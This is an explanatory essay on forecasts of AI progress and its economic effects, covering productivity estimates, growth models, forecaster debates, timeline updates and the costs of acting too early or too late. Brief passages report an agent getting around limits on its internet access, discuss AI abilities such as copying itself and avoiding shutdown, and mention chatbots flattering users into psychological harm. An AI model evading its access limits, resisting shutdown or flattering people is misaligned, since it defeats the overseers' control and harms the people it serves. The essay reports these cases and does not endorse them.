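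They also criticise a popular chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, because anything that gets so much attention attracts curious people, and a year later the number had apparently only doubled. However, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users by October 2025, so the slowdown didn't last. Hours of use support their view better. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that time is a poor measure of importance, since people spend only minutes a week on Amazon. That is true of a purchase or a single large decision, but it is harder to see how AI could replace much ordinary work without being used for many hours.

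### What they wrote in 2026

By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were applying the framework to particular occupations. Their *At a glance* lists essays arguing that AI won't replace software engineers and won't automatically make legal services cheaper. Their 2025 guide had already suggested one reason legal services might not get cheaper. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce more arguments, each does more work but neither gains an advantage, and the client may not save anything.

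In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan also replied in *AI as Normal Technology* to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly, citing average economic growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures fit the normal-technology thesis but are weak evidence for it, because a forecaster who expects AI to transform research in 2027 and offices some years later would also have expected them in May 2026.

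Thompson was more worried about misuse, and Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that an attacker can do harm with AI without going through slow organisational change. The same is largely true of an AI company that uses its own models for research. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI will spread slowly is therefore more convincing for hospitals, law firms and other large organisations than for the small group of AI companies that matters most in AI 2027.

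They have also become more explicit about what could prove them wrong. In the 2025 guide, they argued that the framework would apply even if AI could improve itself, because many limits on AI's effects lie outside the technology, but they added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" a break such as self-improvement makes future effects unlike past ones. He still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

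Some of their predictions are specific enough to check. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting political events such as elections. That has held so far, but only narrowly, since several models had roughly matched individual superforecasters by 2026. A commenter in *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, recalls Narayanan saying he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Coding agents now work for long periods without help, as he and Kapoor acknowledge, but assistants for everyday tasks have been slower to find users.

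### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu turned the case for modest effects into a short calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It estimates how much AI will add over ten years to total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital:

gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with 19.9% of the work in the American economy, measured by its value. Another study suggested that using AI would be profitable within ten years for 23% of that work, which leaves 4.6% of the total. Experiments with AI tools suggested that they cut labour costs by 27% on average. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so the saving on the whole task is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

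He lowered this to about 0.53% because the experiments covered tasks that are fairly easy to learn and have clear measures of success. Total output would grow somewhat more than productivity because firms would also invest more, but it would still rise by only about 1% over the decade.

The 23% is the least certain of these numbers. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a system designed for one task. A language model can do many tasks without being rebuilt, and its price is falling. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. The table changes only the 23%.

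| Share of exposed work where AI is profitable | Share of all work affected | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (Acemoglu) | 4.6% | 0.66% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 19.9% | 2.9% |

Even the last row gives less than 0.3% a year. To add 10% over the decade, AI would have to cut the cost of all the exposed work by half, or save 14.4% on about 70% of all work. For a large effect, AI would therefore have to do much more than the tools in Acemoglu's data, not just cost less. *AI and Growth* (2024), by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, uses the same formula with different choices and reaches a median estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's.

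The Korea Times commentary *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) makes a similar calculation with whole industries instead of tasks. It puts manufacturing, law and banking at roughly 20% of the American and British economies, and concludes that doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%. Even that assumes customers want twice as much from those industries. If people want the same mix of goods and services as before, doubling productivity in those industries frees a tenth of the economy's resources, and spreading these across all industries raises output by about 11%.

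Acemoglu's formula works well for small changes to a known list of tasks. It leaves out work that nobody does today and scientific discoveries that AI might make. He considered large effects from these unlikely within ten years, but that was a judgement about AI, not a result of the calculation.

### Growth that feeds back into investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, instead assumes that the share of tasks AI can do grows as investors pay for more chips and better methods. Workers move to the tasks that remain, output rises, and investors put part of the extra output into more AI. With Epoch's default settings, growth reaches rates that no large economy has sustained.

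The reason is easiest to see in a simplified version. Economists often describe output with this formula:

*Y* = *A* × *K*<sup>α</sup> × *L*<sup>1−α</sup>

*Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent α (alpha) is about one third. Doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 26%, because each worker can use only so many machines.

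Now suppose machines can do all the work, including the work people do today. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and the economy's growth rate is:

growth rate = *s* × *v* − *d*

Here *s* is the share of output that goes into new machinery, *v* is how much a dollar's worth of machinery produces in a year, and *d* is the share of machinery that wears out each year. Suppose *s* is 30% and *d* is 10%. If machinery pays for itself in one year (*v* = 1), the economy grows by 20% a year and doubles in less than four years. If machinery takes two and a half years to pay for itself (*v* = 0.4), the economy grows by only 2% a year.

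So replacing labour leads to explosive growth only if the replacements are also cheap. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicts American growth will rise to between 10% and 15% a year. With the same *s* and *d*, growth that fast would require machinery to pay for itself in about 14 to 18 months. A dollar of today's buildings and machinery supports roughly 30 cents of output a year, even with people to operate it. Computer chips running useful software might do much better, but a construction robot also needs motors, materials and repairs.

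GATE is more realistic than this formula. It includes the cost of investing too quickly, and in it the tasks that people still do can hold back the rest of the economy. It also models research, which can accelerate growth because a better design improves every machine that uses it. But its default settings assume that AI can do every task once there is enough effective compute. Someone who doubts that assumption will reject the forecast even if they accept the economics.

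In a 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to this kind of forecast. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive and considered explosive growth plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly. But they saw no basis for high confidence, because regulation and physical bottlenecks might still prevent it. That seems about right, since these models show that very fast growth is possible under certain conditions but not when AI will meet them.

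### A technology that can help install itself

An electric motor couldn't help redesign the factory around it, but AI can already do some of the IT work and staff training that Alexander expects it to take over. This may shorten the stages in which companies build products and people learn to use them. Price is also less of an obstacle than it was for electricity. Epoch's researchers estimate that the price of AI has fallen 54 times as fast as the price of electricity did.

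Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. Households adopted the internet gradually because computers were expensive and there were few websites, whereas anyone with a phone can try a new AI model on the day it comes out. They think this easier access has made diffusion slightly faster, but that it feels much faster because people constantly have to decide whether to use the latest tool.

Reorganisation is harder to speed up. AI can propose that a bank merge two departments, but their managers may object, and somebody has to decide who is responsible when the new arrangement fails. Kapoor and Narayanan are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents could be drop-in replacements for workers without careful testing and integration. The history of electric motors is another reason for doubt, because replacing a factory's steam engine with a motor and changing nothing else was easy but brought only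 a small part of the benefit.

The comparison with electricity fails in one important way, because power was a small part of most factories' costs and making it cheaper could save only a little. Wages are more than half the cost of what an economy produces. If an AI could do an employee's job equally well for a tenth of the price, a firm would save a great deal even if it changed nothing else. It's doubtful that current AI can do that for many jobs, but the history of electricity isn't a good reason to think that an AI that could would also take 40 years to have a large effect.

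New firms can also avoid reorganising, just as growing industries could build factories for electricity from the start. A small accounting firm designed around AI might take customers from an older firm before the older firm finishes its first AI trial. This should work best in fields that are easy to enter, such as software and marketing. It will work less well for hospitals and banks, which need licences, expensive equipment and the trust of people who have a lot to lose.

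### If AI did all computer-based work

Some work would remain even if AI could do everything that people do at a computer. In *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020), Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of all wages. These figures are a rough guide to how much work an AI without a body could take over.

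A simple model shows how much the remaining work would limit the economy. Suppose AI does a share *f* of all tasks at almost no cost, and everyone who used to do them moves to the other tasks. The most that output can grow is:

largest increase = (1 / (1 − *f*))<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

The exponent depends on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The formula applies when σ is below 1. When σ is zero, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions.

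| Share of tasks AI does | Largest output, fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Largest output, some substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times today's | 1.6 times |
| 40% | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |

At 40%, roughly the share in Dingel and Neiman's estimate, output would become 2.8 times as large. That would be an enormous change, though the remaining work keeps it well short of an explosion. This gain alone would make the economy grow by almost 11% a year if it took ten years, or about 3.5% a year if it took thirty. The time firms need to adopt AI can therefore mean the difference between an unprecedented boom and strong but familiar growth.

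Even these limits may be too high for the first decade, because laid-off accountants would need time to retrain as electricians or nurses. Builders would also need more materials and land, and some customers would still want a person to look after their children or parents. The bottlenecks weaken only when AI begins to do physical work too, so robots matter much more to forecasts of growth than to forecasts of AI research.

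People can change the legal limits on how AI is used. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI can't fully take over a medical researcher's job, however capable it is, unless society lets it run large experiments on patients, and they think society shouldn't and won't. A government could relax less important rules if it saw another country getting richer without them. The AI Futures Project suggests that superintelligent AI could also persuade officials to cut bureaucratic rules, but nobody has evidence of how well that would work. Officials might instead respond by adding rules.

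The Economist's *The AI boom* acknowledges that AI able to do almost anything a typical person can might break the historical pattern, and notes that the sustained growth that came with steam power was itself unprecedented. History is a good guide to how slowly a hospital will reorganise around a tool that doctors must still supervise, but a much poorer guide to an economy in which AI and robots can also do the supervising, building and repairs.

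## Why forecasters read the same evidence differently

Forecasters who have seen the same graphs, surveys and adoption figures still give dates that are decades apart. A few have discussed the disagreement with someone from the other side to find out why. Hardly any of them changed their minds, but they did identify which assumptions produce the different dates.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy,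 and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

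Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, close to the concerned group's 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do this, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

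The groups were much closer on a longer timescale. When asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. So a good part of their disagreement about this century seems to be about speed.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The much-debated near-term economic effects of AI were a weak crux, and so was progress in many AI abilities.

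An example from the project shows why the answer to even a good question often changes people's estimates so little. Someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a one-in-five chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, which is the more likely outcome, their estimate rises to 29.7%, a change of less than five points that takes them further from the sceptics. If both sides expected the answer to one question to bring their estimates together, those estimates would already be closer.

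Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to the groups' different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals when humans reached new continents. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the project can't show how much a typical forecaster would change their forecast.

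### Whether agency is harder than reasoning

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were colleagues at Epoch AI and had the same data when they recorded their debate, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (Erdil and Barnett, 2025), released in March. Erdil said it would be about 35 years before economic growth exceeded 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, and Barnett said 10 to 15.

Erdil was impressed by AI's progress in mathematics but thought it mattered less than agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when circumstances change. He drew on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy. Evolution refined those skills over a very long time, so they look simple only because everybody has them.

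Erdil offered a way to tell which skills these are. Taking chess programs from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion required about a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined. People differ far less in how much food they need to survive. The huge spread in chess ability suggests that evolution never optimised people for the game. By the same reasoning, skills that vary little between people, such as handling objects, should be harder for AI to match. Erdil accepts that there are counterexamples.

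His best evidence was two puzzles that models failed. In one, a password is in one of 16 numbered files, and the model has to pay to open each file. The model is also told that if a file is empty, every file with a lower number is empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but even reasoning models opened files at random. In the other, the password is in one of ten files, opening each file costs $1, and finding the password earns $3. A search takes five or six tries on average, so it is better not to play, but the models usually played and lost money.

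Barnett agreed that the models did foolish things, but pointed out that newer models keep solving examples like these. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models went from little better than guessing to beating the hired experts within about a year. He also suggested measuring progress by counting the domains AI has mastered. By his count, it mastered games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematics in the mid-2020s. If only three or four domains remain, AI might master them all in 10 to 15 years.

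Erdil replied that AI had mastered those domains while computing power grew about a billionfold, and that it can't grow that much again soon. He also distrusted the count, because people have often thought AI lacked only one or two abilities, then discovered others once it had acquired those. Erdil and Barnett both expected AI to master another domain before 2030, but Erdil guessed that it wouldn't be agency.

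He said that rapid progress on agency would change his mind, for instance in Pokémon games that a model had no walkthrough for. At the time, Claude had needed about 72 hours to get through one cave in Pokémon Red. It has since finished two Pokémon games, and models have improved very quickly at ARC-AGI-3's small games, which come without instructions. This is close to the progress he described, though doing a job still requires much more than playing a small game.

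Events have also weakened his view that agency would need a new method. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin recalls how coding agents suddenly became useful at the end of 2025. As far as he could tell, this happened without progress on the ingredients people had said were missing, such as continual learning. More data, computing power and reinforcement learning seemed to have been enough.

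AI still does badly at work that is harder to check. The bank balance of a San Francisco shop run by Luna, a Claude-based manager, fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Luna handled daily operations but did almost no strategic planning. It also ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom and put the spares on sale. In a new test of month-long office projects, the best model met every requirement only about 3% of the time. Wiblin thinks AI is clearly getting better at messy work, but that nobody can yet tell whether its performance there is catching up with its performance on clean tasks. Barnett's dates depend on it catching up fairly soon.

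### What the AI 2027 authors and their critics agree on

In July 2025, some of the people behind AI 2027 and *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. In November, Kapoor and Narayanan signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the AI 2027 authors and Nicholas Carlini, who had organised it.

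The signatories agreed that AI might beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that at the end of 2029 it might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website. Both could be true because an AI can do a task well on average and still occasionally fail in ways no travel agent would.

They defined strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. They all expected AI to spread gradually, like a normal technology, until strong AGI exists, but thought the result would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade.

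Kapoor and Narayanan don't think a laboratory can build strong AGI by making language models larger, because the system would have to learn from the real world, at the real world's pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. AI 2027 predicts that automated AI research will remove the obstacles much sooner. Both sides accept that benchmark scores exaggerate how useful AI is, but they disagree about how much.

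At the time, both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 team wrote that they agreed "only barely". In November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, so the two sides may no longer agree about the next few years.

In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why their conversations with the AI 2027 team are difficult. When the team asks what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will look much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045 and regards the lack of a detailed scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios make sense only to someone who already shares the team's assumptions. They also admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely rather than slightly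 wrong.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Published dates differ partly because forecasters are predicting different milestones, but forecasters also disagree about the same milestone. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from November 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each estimated when AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

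The choice of what to compare AI with can matter just as much. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimates that people who could work remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide. He treats that as roughly the revenue the AI industry would have once AI could do all their work, and he uses the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue to track the industry's growth. When he wrote, that revenue had to double about seven more times to reach $20 trillion. The table shows how long seven doublings take if the first takes a year and growth then slows by a fixed proportion with each doubling.

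| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50% (the same amount added every year) | 127 years |

Erdil's own curve, which also assumes a slowdown of about 30% per doubling, gives roughly 20 years. He bases the slowdown on the history of the internet. By his figures, internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. Extrapolating only the recent AI trend from the same data gives seven or eight years. So far the trend has predicted better, since AI companies' revenue grew faster in 2025 and early 2026 than it had before. Erdil had already changed his mind once because of fast revenue growth. In 2023 he thought the leading companies might be earning $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years. Less than three years later,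 press reports put the annualised revenue of both OpenAI and Anthropic well inside that range.

Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that AI would enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and that this would make most calculations about its limits irrelevant. Erdil gave only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, AI progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the supply of chips no more than doubled. He expects explosive growth, but only after AI has automated much of the economy and can help build more chips. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* examines another obstacle, the limit on how much of their work even millions of automated researchers can do in parallel.

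Forecasters without access to company data also have to decide how much to trust people who have it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, gives a little weight to company researchers who kept predicting, in public and in private, that AI would soon automate AI research. Wiblin notes a similar problem with reinforcement learning. Companies may know how much training on checkable tasks improves AI's performance on other tasks, but they haven't published it. If the effect is weak, AI would be excellent at coding but mediocre at running a shop, as Erdil's argument would predict.

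Forecasters' medians look more precise than they are. Erdil said in the March 2025 debate that AI might be able to do any remote job in about 30 years. In the essay he published a month later, his median for automating all remote work was about 20 years.

### Why dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026

In under two years, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. It also changed its main milestone during that period, so its dates for strong AGI can't be compared directly with those for the Automated Coder.

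| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI 2027 team's joint statement attributes the later dates to events since April 2025 and to a better model. By then, many other people had also become less impressed with AI. Wiblin recalls that reasoning models seemed to help with fewer kinds of task than people had hoped, and that agents were too unreliable to use. GPT-5 was in line with the trend but disappointed the public. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take a decade to fix. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote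 that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

The April 2026 forecasts gave earlier dates mostly because of time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, he also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one.

The best 80% horizon at the time was about 1.5 hours. If horizons double at a steady rate, AI would need about five and a half years under the old assumptions to reach three years of work. The faster doubling time alone brings that forward by 18 months, and the lower requirement alone by nine. Together they cut the wait to about three and a half years. The project's model gives earlier dates because it includes accelerating growth, but it is sensitive to the same two numbers, one of which came from new measurements and the other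 from Kokotajlo's judgement.

In the first half of 2026, Wiblin's expectations moved about a year earlier, which he thinks is typical of people who follow AI closely. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* nearly doubles the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. Since a few months of good or bad news can change forecasts this much, a forecast from October 2025 may reflect that autumn's news more than AI's likely progress in the 2030s.

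The full ranges in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* show that in August the three forecasters largely agreed that an Automated Coder could come soon, but disagreed about how long it might take if it didn't. All of them gave a 10% chance that it would exist by the first half of 2027. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that it would exist by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070.

Some of that caution came from experience. The AI Futures Project explains that Lifland added time to its previous model's forecast to allow for unknown mistakes, and that he now thinks he was right to. He added time again, but less than before. Halstead thought his model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident, so he lowered it to 60%.

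### Incentives and selection

AI companies need investors to believe that their products will soon be worth far more, so their leaders have a financial reason to predict fast progress. People who expect slow progress also have a stake in their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their thesis into a book, and LeCun's company sells an alternative to language models.

But motives are a poor guide to people's predictions. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, yet he expected AGI no earlier than 2045, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025). The podcast's host has invested in Mechanize. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have also signed a statement asking for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development, which seems unlikely to attract investors.

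Selection may matter more than money. Someone who expects AGI within five years has a good reason to join an AI company, while someone who thinks the idea is silly may never apply. Agreement among a company's staff therefore partly reflects who wanted to work there. Similarly, members of the concerned group in the 2023 project came through a network where worry about AI is common. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think trust in peers' information is a more likely explanation for this than a desire to fit in.

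None of this refutes anyone's argument. The AI Futures Project points out that if nobody at the AI companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be some evidence for it. That is right, but the evidence is weak, because companies that attract believers would probably employ some people who expect this whether or not automation was close. A claim from someone with a stake in the outcome deserves more weight when others can check it. It doesn't matter much who points to a rising benchmark score, but readers have to take a prediction based on unpublished results almost entirely on trust.

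### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project noticed that it had never said clearly whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI development. Its documents implied they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed they didn't. The project decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as was technically feasible, which it thought more informative than guessing how much people would slow it down.

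A reader who wants to know what will happen therefore has to add an estimate of any slowdown. The pauses of 2026 suggest that there will be some. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training in August. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing other training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access.

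A two-week pause at one company delays the industry by at most two weeks, and probably less, because rivals keep working and the company can continue other research. A lasting slowdown would matter much more, since a milestone two years away would take four if every company worked at half speed. By July, Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had all called for the ability to coordinate a pause if evidence showed one was needed. Wiblin, who decided against signing a well-known call for a pause in 2023, now thinks the benefits of slowing down nearly outweigh the drawbacks.

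Kokotajlo's team has imagined a much longer delay in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox. The United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and to verify that both comply, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. The same person can consistently think that superintelligence is technically possible before 2030 and hope that nobody builds it for another decade.

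A forecast that assumes no slowdown is harder to check. If an Automated Coder hasn't appeared by 2030, a forecaster could blame pauses in development, and it would be hard to show how much difference they had made. Forecasters could reduce this problem by saying in advance how long each kind of pause would delay progress, though it would still be hard to tell a company that stopped for safety from one that was stuck.

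### The cost of each mistake

Many people who expect fast progress argue that underestimating it is the worse mistake. Safety research, lawmaking and training officials take years, so a government that waits for proof may start too late. If a government prepares early and AGI arrives decades later than expected, the government has spent some money early but still has most of what it paid for. Wiblin adds that even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2036, society has very little time to absorb such a shock.

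False alarms also do harm. Halting AI development would delay useful medicines and products along with the dangers. The Asterisk statement's signatories agree that AI's spread through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its risks by using it. Officials may also pay less attention to the next warning if the last one was wrong. AI as Normal Technology points out that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which hasn't happened on the scale they feared, while hardly anyone foresaw the psychological harm some people have suffered from flattering chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, meaning institutions that can respond quickly to whatever goes wrong, over preparation for one predicted future.

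Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate AI progress depends on the proposed policy. Suppose that being unprepared for very fast progress would do 100 units of harm. Requiring outside audits would do 1 unit of harm and prevent a tenth of the damage, so it is worthwhile if the chance of very fast progress is above 10%. A long halt would do 30 units of harm and prevent half of the damage, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 60%. Someone who puts the chance at 30% should support the audits and oppose the halt. Someone who includes human extinction in the possible harm will use a far larger number than 100, and might support the halt at very low odds. Much then depends on whether the halt would work, which is at least as hard to estimate as the date of AGI.

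The harm of preparing too late is a reason to act before being sure, but not a reason to predict an earlier date. Someone who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 should say 20%, even if they think governments ought to prepare as though it were likely. If they say 50% to get attention, anyone who has already allowed for the harm of being late will count that harm twice.

People can also agree on precautions without agreeing on dates. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI 2027 authors all want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments that understand the technology. They also want the public to learn quickly about any rapid self-improvement by AI, although only the AI 2027 authors expect it to lead to superintelligence.
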